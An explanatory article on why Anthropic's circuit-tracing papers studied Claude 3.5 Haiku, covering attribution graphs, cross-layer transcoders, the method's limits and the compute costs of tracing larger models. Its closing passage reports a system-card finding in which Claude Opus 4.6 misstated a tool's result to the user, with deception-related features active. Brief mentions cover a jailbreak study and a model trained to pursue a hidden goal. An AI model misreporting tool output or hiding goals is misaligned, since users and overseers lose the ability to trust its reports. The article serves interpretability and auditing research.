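# Why Anthropic chose Claude 3.5 Haiku for circuit tracing instead of a larger or open model

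## How circuit tracing works and which models Anthropic traced

Circuit tracing maps the internal steps a language model takes to reach a particular output. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the method in two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and tests it mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then selling to customers. Anthropic also had larger Claude models, and other companies had published models that anyone can download and inspect. The researchers' reasons for choosing Haiku depend partly on what the method requires of a model and what it can reveal about one.

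Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can follow. This is difficult because nobody writes those computations. Training produces them by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the model predicts text well, without any record of what the numbers do.

### Layers, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and produces one new token at a time. Claude is a transformer, in which every token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer of the model in turn reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within a single position, using many small units called neurons. To complete "the capital of the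 state containing Dallas is", for example, the model needs attention to carry information from "Dallas" to "is", the position where it produces the next token.

Each neuron in a language model outputs a number, called its activation. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so finding out what each neuron responds to is mostly a poor way to understand the model. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

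To find better units, Anthropic's researchers train a second network to re-express the model's activity in a much larger set of units, called features. The training pushes this network to use only a few features at once. Each feature is active on few inputs and often represents a concept people can recognise. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text snippets on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. One feature in Haiku is active on words for "capital" in several languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. Another is active on landmarks in central Texas and makes the model more likely to output the token "Austin".

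The labels are rough. In the 18-layer model, one feature that the researchers grouped under "Michael Jordan" is more active on the word "synergy". Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

### From a trained stand-in to a tested graph

The work starts with training a cross-layer transcoder, which is also where most of the cost lies. A cross-layer transcoder is a stand-in for the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the activations of the features at that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) for the transcoder's estimate of what the real MLP outputs there. Then:

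a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Training adjusts the numbers in the matrices E and D. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that discourages features from being active. The penalty keeps the number of features active at any one token on the order of a hundred, out of 30 million in the largest transcoder for Haiku. Without it, the features would be no easier to interpret than neurons.

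Letting a feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. Models often pass the same signal through successive layers, amplifying it as they go. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features when they used a simpler transcoder that treats each layer separately. The cross-layer version combined them all into features at the first layer. The drawback is that a graph can hide a loop that the real model runs through.

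After training the transcoder, the researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's output for every MLP output in the original model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. That is a respectable score for a model with all its MLP layers replaced, but errors build up from layer to layer, and a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time cannot explain a given answer.

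So the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt, as *Circuit Tracing* describes. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the residual stream, and hold both fixed. At every layer and position, they also add an error node equal to the gap between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. This local replacement model gives exactly the original's output. The match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Freezing the attention patterns and rescaling factors makes one feature's direct effect on another equal to the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.

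Those products become the arrows of an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced other features and the output for one prompt. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see where its activity came from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along every path and drops the weakest. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group related ones by hand.

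Since the graph describes the stand-in, any mechanism it shows is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the real model, or inject features that were not active, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the arithmetic that produced the graph, so the informative part of the test is the effect further down the chain. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

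### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The introductory example in the Haiku paper is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Haiku might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data.

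The graph contains a two-step route. Features for Dallas and, to a lesser extent, features for the word "state" activate a group of features for Texas. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name some capital city. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group together raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through features specific to saying "Austin". Another arrow skips the Texas features and runs directly from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

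*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that, without intervention, Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features dropped and the model predicted other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it produced words that are not capitals.

They then tried to change the intermediate step directly. Running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas gave them a graph of the same shape, with California features where the Texas features had been. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and injected the California ones. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, but Haiku now answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with features from four other prompts:

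| Features injected in place of Texas | Injection strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence that Haiku's answer depends largely on an internal step that represents the state. If the model had only memorised "Austin" as the ending, replacing Texas with California should not have produced Sacramento. The California and Georgia swaps are the strongest evidence, because the other three needed an injection four times as strong, which pushes the model far from its normal behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for places other than US states fit less naturally into this circuit.

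### The 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

The 18-layer model, called 18L in the papers, is a small research model that Anthropic has not released. It has only been pretrained to predict the next token of general text, so it continues whatever text it receives. Ameisen and colleagues traced how it completes an invented acronym (it continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG") and how it names basketball as Michael Jordan's sport. They also used it for many of their measurements of the method's accuracy.

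Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024. After pretraining it to predict text, Anthropic finetuned it into an assistant that converses, admits ignorance and refuses harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues describe it as the company's "lightweight production model", where "production" means that customers were using it. At the time, Anthropic sold Claude in three tiers. Haiku was the smallest, fastest and cheapest, Sonnet was in the middle, and Opus was the largest and most expensive.

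The researchers trained the transcoder for the 18-layer model on pretraining text alone and the one for Haiku on a mix of pretraining and finetuning data, reflecting how each model had been trained. Haiku's features were richer than the smaller model's, and the researchers traced more behaviours in it. Besides the Dallas prompt, the Haiku case studies cover rhyming poems, several languages, addition, medical diagnosis, false answers about unfamiliar people, refusals, and a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. In one study, the researchers check whether the reasoning that Haiku writes out matches its internal computation. In another, they examine a variant of Haiku that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal.

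### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to pin down, and it depends on their own judgment of what counts as satisfying. The prompts were also short, and the team had not scaled the method past about a hundred tokens. Tracing loses information at each step of a long chain of reasoning, so the success rate would presumably have been lower on the long documents and conversations that customers give Claude.

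The published case studies are selected successes, which the researchers call existence proofs. The poetry study shows that Haiku chose a rhyme in advance for one couplet, but not how often it does so. The team also looked at other poems and found features for planned words in about half of them. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may not have learned the relevant features.

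The original method had a large gap in explaining attention. It freezes attention patterns, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt". Haiku supplies "Sally", and the graph is little more than an arrow from "Sally" to "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model picked 1945 over the other dates. The researchers found their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

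Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap, again on Haiku. The researchers broke attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that receives the information and one at the position that supplies it. In the World War II question, the relevant parts of the attention layers favoured positions where a "correct answer" feature is active. The model's answer shifted when they suppressed that feature on the right option and injected it on a wrong one. But positions compete for attention, and the researchers still needed manual inspection to work out why the model passed over the alternatives.

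Other gaps arise because whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce ends up in error nodes, which nobody can interpret or trace further back. In one test in Ameisen and colleagues, a model refused a garbled request for malware, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show where the refusal came from. Graphs also include only active features by default, which makes it hard to explain why a model did not do something, such as refuse.

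The transcoder may also produce the right MLP output through a different mechanism from the original model's. To measure this, the researchers made the same changes to activations in the original model and its local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. Each graph also covers only a single prompt. In a later review with researchers from several organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors note that a graph can trace how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general.

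This limits what the method can contribute to safety. In the Haiku paper, Lindsey and colleagues hope that tools of this kind will let researchers audit models for deception or hidden goals. They caution that finding nothing wrong with a model using the present method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method would have a significant chance of missing a problem.

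## What Anthropic said about the choice, and what it meant by a frontier model

Anthropic's researchers do not appear to explain in either of the March 2025 papers why they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of a larger Claude or an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). They describe Haiku in a few phrases, and in one case study they give a reason for preferring it to the 18-layer model. Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, later talked about wanting methods that work on real models. This is the closest to a stated motive, and any other explanation is inference.

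### Statements in the two papers

Lindsey and colleagues call Haiku "lightweight" and, within a few lines, also describe it as a frontier model. They write that other researchers had already studied many of the same behaviours, but that the new methods offer additional insight "in the context of a frontier model". Ameisen and colleagues also call Haiku a frontier model, in their abstract and when introducing the case studies. Neither group defines the term in its paper.

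The only explicit preference for Haiku is in the study of addition, where Ameisen and colleagues switch to it from the 18-layer model because "the patterns are clearer and show the same structure". This explains why they chose Haiku to illustrate a structure that both models show. It doesn't explain why a whole paper of case studies uses Haiku, or why Anthropic chose it over Sonnet, Opus or the open-weight models.

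Lindsey and colleagues compare Haiku with a smaller model, but not with Sonnet or Opus. They report, for example, that Haiku shares more of its features between languages than "a smaller, less capable model" does. Their open questions include how the mechanisms differ between models and change with scale, so they were not assuming that Haiku could represent every Claude model. They also conjecture that "more advanced models" may have more sophisticated circuits for tracking their own knowledge, which suggests that they did not consider Haiku the most advanced model.

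According to the acknowledgements, the case study on hidden goals used a variant of Haiku that other Anthropic researchers had built, and a colleague had already trained sparse autoencoders (an older kind of feature-finding network) on it. Other people at the company were thus using Haiku for research, which would have made it a convenient subject. It isn't clear whether their work influenced the circuit-tracing team's choice or whether both groups chose Haiku for the same reasons.

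### Ameisen on "real" models

Ameisen came closest to giving a motive in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast interview from spring 2025. He had been finetuning Anthropic's production models before he moved to interpretability. When he moved, the interpretability team had published work on extracting features from a model that he recalled had perhaps one layer. Its earlier paper on induction heads, the attention heads that let a model repeat text it has already seen, used a two-layer model. His main concern was whether interpretability was "ever going to work on a real model". He said scaling it up took a lot of effort, but the methods now "work on the models that we care about".

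This is decent evidence about why the team did not stop at the 18-layer model. It is weaker evidence about everything else, because "real" could describe many models. It certainly describes Sonnet and Opus, and if it just means a model that people use, it also describes Llama and Gemma, the open-weight families from Meta and Google. "The models that we care about" sounds narrower and probably means Claude, though Ameisen didn't say so. He was also looking back over several years of research, not describing the choice of Haiku.

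Two of his other remarks suggest reasons to study a Claude model in particular. He argued that as companies put models into more workflows, it becomes scarier to know nothing about how they work, so understanding should keep pace with capability and deployment. That favours studying a model that customers use. He also said that some of the research questions came from his own use of Claude and other models. He had noticed that Claude sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes and seems to have a slightly different personality in French than in English, which would naturally lead someone to look inside Claude. However, both reasons apply to Sonnet as well as Haiku.

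Ameisen told the hosts of Latent Space that newcomers can do interpretability research on open-weight models without a large cluster, sometimes on a laptop, and that the feature-finding networks already available for some Gemma and Llama models work pretty well. In that conversation, he didn't mention any reason the team might have had for avoiding open-weight models.

He said that once the infrastructure exists, going from a prompt to a graph takes minutes, and he thought a follow-up study of one jailbreak had taken colleagues only a few days. After the team had trained a transcoder for Haiku, another case study on Haiku took little extra work, while the same study on a different model would have required training a new transcoder first. This helps explain why the team stayed with Haiku for so many case studies, but not why it trained its big transcoder on Haiku in the first place.

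The notes to another interview, TWIML AI's *Exploring the "Biology" of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, refer only to "Claude" and give no reason for choosing one Claude model over another. TWIML AI published the interview on 14 April 2025, less than three weeks after the papers came out. The team may still have had a particular reason, and Ameisen's colleagues may have explained it in other talks or posts.

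### Three meanings of "frontier model"

"Frontier model" can mean one of the most capable models in the world, one of the largest, or a current commercial model from a leading developer. The same model often fits all three descriptions, so people rarely separate them. The differences matter for Haiku, partly because the claim that safety research needs frontier models is about the most capable ones.

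Claude 3.5 Haiku was strong for its size. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement of 22 October 2024, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, that it matched Claude 3 Opus on many evaluations. Opus was the largest model of the previous generation and had been Anthropic's best when it came out in March 2024. On a later product page, *Claude 4.5 Haiku*, Anthropic went further and said that Claude 3.5 Haiku "surpassed" Opus on many intelligence benchmarks. Both claims come from the company selling the model, and neither rules out that Opus did better on other tests. Still, they suggest that Anthropic's smallest model was roughly level with the best it had offered seven months earlier.

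When Anthropic announced Haiku, it also launched a better model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new Sonnet scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, Expands AI with 'Computer Use'* (2024), that was higher than any other publicly available model. PPC Land reported that the earlier Sonnet had scored 33.4%. Anthropic also launched computer use for the new Sonnet, but not for Haiku. This feature let the model operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. On OSWorld, which tests this skill, Sonnet scored 14.9% using screenshots alone, and the next-best AI system scored 7.8%.

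It is fair to say Haiku was near the most capable models in October 2024, if "near" is loose enough to include a model at the level of Claude 3 Opus. It's hard to say the same for March 2025, when the papers came out. Haiku was further behind by then, as Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and several companies were selling models that reason at length before they answer.

Haiku was the smallest of Anthropic's three tiers, so it was not among the largest models on either date. Anthropic has not published its parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size. One of Latent Space's hosts tried to estimate Haiku's depth by counting the layers in a published graph and got 20. Ameisen replied that the replacement model has the same number of layers as Haiku, but that each graph shows only some of the features, so the count is at best a minimum.

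Haiku does qualify as a current commercial model from a leading developer. Amazon announced on 4 November 2024 that Haiku was generally available through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and Haiku was still in production when Lindsey and colleagues published. Of the three meanings, only this one clearly fits Haiku in both months, so it is probably close to what the researchers meant. In *Circuit Tracing*, the phrase also distinguishes Haiku from a small research model that no customer had ever used.

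Anthropic's use of "frontier" elsewhere is too loose to settle what it meant here. In October 2024 the company called Claude 3.5 Sonnet the first frontier AI model to offer computer use, as PPC Land reported. Sonnet was both highly capable and on sale, so the word could have referred to either. A later Anthropic product page credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "frontier performance" and recommends Haiku 4.5 for speed and high volume, which suggests the word refers to capability. But one customer quoted on that page calls Haiku 4.5 a "fast frontier model", while another describes its coding as "near-frontier". The label alone is therefore not evidence that circuit tracing had been shown to work on the most capable models of March 2025.

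### Three rivals that an explanation must rule out

Anthropic's own statements don't settle why it chose Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the possible reasons have to be judged on how well they fit. The team could have traced a larger Claude, traced an open-weight model, or studied only the 18-layer research model. A good explanation has to rule out at least one of these alternatives, and many reasons that sound convincing don't. For example, Haiku took few resources to study, but that doesn't explain why the team chose it over the 18-layer model, which took even fewer.

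In late 2024, the larger Claude models were Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic never released a Claude 3.5 Opus. On the day Anthropic announced Haiku, the software developer Willison (2024) guessed in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that the company had cancelled it. It is easy to see why Anthropic would pass over Claude 3 Opus, which was older and larger than Haiku and, on many tests, no better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached customers only about a month before the papers came out. Even if Anthropic's staff had the model earlier, that was very late for a project that had to train a transcoder and then work through many case studies.

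It is much harder to explain why Anthropic did not trace Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet was more capable than Haiku, customers were using it, and its first version had been on sale since June 2024. Haiku's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, three months later than Sonnet's, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, but it seems unlikely that a team would pick a model for a major interpretability project on that basis. The question of why Anthropic did not trace a larger Claude is therefore mostly a question about Sonnet.

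The 18-layer model is an unusual alternative because the team did not reject it. The question is why the researchers did the extra work of building a second transcoder, with three times as many features as the largest one for the 18-layer model.

The table shows how five possible reasons for the choice apply to each of the three alternatives. The answers are first impressions, and evidence about cost, behaviour and training could change some of them.

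| Possible reason | Rules out a larger Claude? | Rules out an open-weight model? | Rules out the 18-layer model alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower computing cost | Yes, if cost rises steeply with size | No, small open-weight models are also cheap | No, it costs even less |
| Richer behaviour | No, a larger Claude should have more | Only the weaker ones | Yes |
| Safety training | No, larger Claudes have it too | No, many have had some | Yes |
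| Inside access | No, Anthropic has the same access | Partly, since Anthropic can download the parameters but usually not the training data | No, Anthropic built it |
| Being a Claude model that customers use | No, Sonnet and Opus are too | Yes | Yes |

None of the five reasons rules out all three alternatives. The last comes closest and best matches Ameisen's remarks about real models and deployment, but it doesn't rule out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was just as much a product as Haiku. Richer behaviour is a good reason to choose a more capable model than the 18-layer one, but the same reasoning favours models more capable than Haiku.

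Lower cost is the only reason in the table for choosing Haiku over Sonnet, but cost alone would have led the team to stay with the 18-layer model. Perhaps the researchers wanted the cheapest model that was still a Claude product. That would exclude Sonnet and Opus on price, open-weight models because Anthropic doesn't sell them, and the 18-layer model because nobody used it. This guess is plausible and fits the phrase "lightweight production model" rather well, but no one at Anthropic gives it as the reason in the papers or in the Latent Space interview. It also assumes that tracing Sonnet would have cost much more than tracing Haiku.

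## What it costs to trace a larger model

Tracing Claude 3.5 Sonnet would almost certainly have cost more than tracing Haiku, though probably not more than Anthropic could afford. For a fixed number of features, the cost of training a cross-layer transcoder rises more slowly than model size. It rises steeply only if a larger model also needs many more features. The main unknown in the cost argument is how many more features Sonnet would have needed.

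### The arithmetic of training a transcoder

The compute needed to train the transcoder depends on how many parameters it has and how much text the researchers train it on. N is the total number of features, L is the number of layers in the model, T is the number of training tokens, and d is the model's width, which is how many numbers the residual stream holds at each token.

A feature needs d parameters to read from the residual stream at its own layer, and another d for every layer it writes to. A feature in the first layer writes to all L layers, while one in the last layer writes only to that layer. The average is about L/2, which gives:

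parameters ≈ N · d · (1 + L/2)

Training a neural network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to compute the output and four to work out how the parameters should change. So:

operations ≈ 6 · N · d · (1 + L/2) · T

Ameisen and colleagues published two compute estimates for Gemma 2 models, which provide a check on this formula. Google DeepMind's Gemma Team lists the models' widths and depths in *Gemma 2* (2024).

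| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Width (d) | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Layers (L) | 26 | 42 |
| Features (N) | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens (T) | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Transcoder parameters, by the formula | 65 billion | 394 billion |
| Operations, by the formula | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²¹ |
| Operations, Anthropic's estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100-hours, Anthropic's estimate | 210 | 3,844 |

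An H100-hour is one hour of work by an Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies use to train AI models. Anthropic's estimates assume the chip runs at half its maximum speed. The formula comes within 3% of both estimates, so it is accurate enough to compare models.

The transcoder for the 9B Gemma model would have more than 40 times as many parameters as Gemma. Training the transcoder would take nearly all of the compute, while running Gemma over the 3 billion training tokens would take less than 1%.

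The formula also implies that the compute needed for tracing rises more slowly than model size. Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices that gain both rows and columns as the model gets wider, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters but only doubles the compute for the transcoder. A model with twice the width and 1.5 times as many layers as another has about six times the parameters, but tracing it with the same number of features and tokens takes only about three times the compute. The largest Gemma 2 model, for example, has about three times the parameters of the 9B model, but by the formula it would take only 1.4 times the compute to trace.

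But a larger model may need more features, because it presumably represents more concepts. Ameisen and colleagues say that even their current transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent. More features also require more training text. The team increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the features nearly quadruples the compute needed for training.

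### What the Haiku run might have cost

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the team trained it on about 3 billion tokens. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, and the team trained it on about 16 billion tokens. If the two models had the same width and depth, the Haiku transcoder would have taken about 16 times as much compute to train. Haiku has at least 20 layers and is probably wider, so the real ratio was probably higher.

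Anthropic hasn't disclosed Haiku's width and depth, so outsiders can't work out what the run cost. If Haiku had the same width and depth as the 9B Gemma, its run would have taken about 123,000 H100-hours. That is 32 times Anthropic's Gemma estimate, because the Haiku run used six times the features and just over five times the tokens. The table compares this figure with estimates for a larger model, first with the same number of features and tokens and then with twice as many of each. Every row is hypothetical, and the rental price of $3 an hour is an assumed round number.

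| Illustrative run | H100-hours | Days on 1,000 H100s | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of Gemma 2 9B, Haiku's features and tokens | 123,000 | 5 | $0.4 million |
| Twice as wide, half as many layers again | 363,000 | 15 | $1.1 million |
| Same larger shape, twice the features and tokens | 1,450,000 | 61 | $4.4 million |

The increase from the first row to the second is fairly modest. A team that had already accepted a sixteenfold increase to get from the 18-layer model to Haiku might well have accepted another threefold increase to get to Sonnet, although the second increase is larger in absolute terms because it starts from a much larger base. The third row would tie up 1,000 chips for two months, and Anthropic would have had other uses for those chips.

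The only public remark about the total cost seems to be Ameisen's comment to Latent Space that the company had spent "millions" and invested "tens of people" in the research. He was setting up a joke about how long it took experts to find out that Claude plans, so the figure is rough, and he didn't separate computing from salaries. Still, it fits a project in which the largest training run was one substantial expense among several.

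The team also trained smaller transcoders for Haiku, with as few as 300,000 features. These took very little computing, because a transcoder with a hundredth of the features needs roughly a ten-thousandth as much. As the Haiku transcoders grew, the team had to increase the penalty on active features, which it hadn't needed to do on the 18-layer model. If a larger model required more unexpected adjustments like this, each failed attempt at full size could take as much computing as the final run.

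### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula counts only arithmetic, but a real run also has to store and move a lot of data. Before training, Ameisen and colleagues run the model on the training text and save its activations at every layer. In their review with researchers from other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues put the storage for 1 billion tokens at more than 130 terabytes for Llama-1B, a small version of Llama. That is consistent with saving two lists of numbers per layer, at two bytes per number. By the same arithmetic, saving all 16 billion tokens for a model shaped like the 9B Gemma would take nearly 10 petabytes, and the larger shape in the table would take three times that. A team can save less at a time and refill the store during training, but it then has to keep running the model.

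Memory is a problem too. A transcoder with 30 million features, for a model the shape of the 9B Gemma, would have about 2.4 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill 4.7 terabytes of memory, while a machine with eight standard H100s has 0.64. Training also needs space for the running averages that the optimiser keeps for each parameter, which Lindsey and colleagues say take up most of the memory. The researchers therefore have to spread the features over many chips.

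The chips then have to keep exchanging results. Each one computes its own features' contribution to the MLP outputs, and the chips must add up these contributions before any of them can adjust its parameters. A cross-layer transcoder has to do this for all layers at once. According to Ameisen and colleagues, each chip does the same amount of arithmetic as it would for a transcoder that treats layers separately, but the network bandwidth it needs is multiplied by the number of layers in the model. A deeper model therefore needs more bandwidth, and slow connections between machines can leave expensive chips idle.

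A small open run gives some idea of how much these overheads matter. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports training one with about a million features on a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, using 300 million tokens. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. The formula predicts about 19 H100-hours at half the chip's maximum speed, so the run took about seven times as long as predicted. Anthropic's engineers may have come much closer to the predicted time, since they had a large cluster and a team supporting it. Still, the H100-hours in the table are better read as a lower bound than as a forecast.

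After training, each graph requires further computation. The software finds what influenced each feature or output by running one backward pass through the original model. With about a hundred active features per token, a 20-token prompt would need about 2,000 passes, and each takes longer in a larger model. The team sometimes saves time by starting from the output and following only the most influential features. A Haiku graph takes minutes, so even if Sonnet were several times as slow, the wait would be annoying but not a reason to avoid the model.

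Somebody then has to read the graph, which can have tens of thousands of arrows even after pruning. Ameisen told Latent Space that the most manual parts were working out what a feature represents and grouping similar features, although he thought Claude could do both. He added that each graph explains one token, so explaining a 6,000-token answer this way would take 6,000 graphs, which he called "not feasible". Most of this work would be much the same for Haiku and Sonnet. Sonnet's graphs might have been more complicated, but the hours researchers spend depend more on how many behaviours they want to explain.

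### Cheaper ways to trace a model

Anthropic could have tried to make tracing Sonnet practical by using a simpler replacement for the MLP layers. The obvious candidate is a per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to the layer they read from. Each of these features needs 2d parameters, and a cross-layer feature in a 42-layer model needs 11 times as many.

Much of this saving disappears in practice because a per-layer transcoder needs more features, often including several copies of the same one, to do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs using equal training compute and found that the cross-layer version was better on some measures and about equal on others. Lindsey and colleagues report that on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, cross-layer transcoders generally did better even with the same number of parameters, though per-layer ones were "not dramatically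 worse".

Per-layer transcoders were also good enough for other people to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, and the library's first version relied on them. A team can also train them a few layers at a time instead of fitting everything into memory at once. A good set of Sonnet graphs would still have taken substantial resources, but per-layer transcoders might have given Anthropic a rough first look.

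Better software could save more. Only about a hundred features are active at any token, but Anthropic's training code multiplied by the parameters of every feature, including the millions whose value was zero. Ameisen and colleagues say that skipping the inactive features could in principle cut the computing by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 21 for a 42-layer model. They didn't implement this, and they warn that it would probably make network communication the bottleneck, so the real saving would be smaller.

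CLT-Forge does include a version of it, which looks up only the active features once few enough are active for this to be faster. In the Llama run, the number of active features fell below 100 within the first third of training. The library also compresses the stored activations, which cut the storage for that run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Storing the numbers less precisely introduced an error of 12.5% in the reconstructed activations. Draye and colleagues still describe cross-layer transcoders as expensive to train and analyse.

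It may even be possible to avoid storing the activations. Some open-source software computes them during training and discards them, but this means the transcoder sees neighbouring tokens together instead of in random order. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. Lindsey and colleagues found that it made training less stable but had little effect on the finished transcoder. The two groups used different models and setups, and it isn't clear which result would apply to a model the size of Sonnet.

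Other shortcuts have had mixed results. One lets features share the parameters that write to a given layer, which reduces the arithmetic to that of a per-layer transcoder. On its own, this did about as well as a per-layer transcoder with the same number of parameters. It matched the full cross-layer transcoder only after the researchers added a direct linear connection from each MLP layer's input to its output, and they were still investigating why.

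The cheapest option is to build graphs from the model's own neurons, which needs no transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues expect that even this would produce interesting insights. Anthropic could therefore have traced Sonnet for less money by accepting messier graphs, but that would have been an unattractive trade for two papers meant to show what the method could do.

### Anthropic's work on larger Claude models

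Anthropic had already studied a larger model in 2024, when it trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle tier of its previous generation. The largest had 34 million features, more than the 30 million it later used for Haiku. This work led to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet that kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge because the researchers had turned up one feature. It is fair to ask why Anthropic couldn't afford 30 million features for the next Sonnet a few months later.

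The 2024 autoencoders covered a single layer, so they needed far fewer parameters per feature than a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder feature needs d parameters to read and d to write, while a cross-layer feature also needs parameters to write to every later layer. With 42 layers, the cross-layer transcoder would have 11 times as many parameters for the same number of features. The 2024 project also had a simpler aim, which was to find concepts in the model without tracing how one led to another.

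One of the hosts of Latent Space recalled that about 60% of the 34 million features never became active. This makes it harder to guess how many features a larger model would need. If most of the extra features do nothing, a team spends more without learning more about the model. Better training might reduce the waste, but simply doubling the feature count for a bigger model might not be worth nearly four times the cost.

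Anthropic had another chance to switch models in July 2025, when Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer for their work on attention. With transcoders, one feature can influence another through any chain of attention heads in the layers between them, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Autoencoders at every layer break these chains into single steps. But the arrows through MLP layers are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt that produced it.

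The researchers stayed with Haiku even though the new method didn't depend on its expensive transcoder and each autoencoder feature needs far fewer parameters than a cross-layer transcoder feature. Cost may have been part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that they wanted to understand cases the original graphs had failed to explain, such as the Aunt Sally prompt, and those cases were all on Haiku.

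By early 2026, Anthropic was tracing its largest tier of model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, describes using attribution graphs to investigate odd behaviour before release. In one test, the researchers gave the model a tool that returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491, and Opus told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model was deliberately lying about the result.

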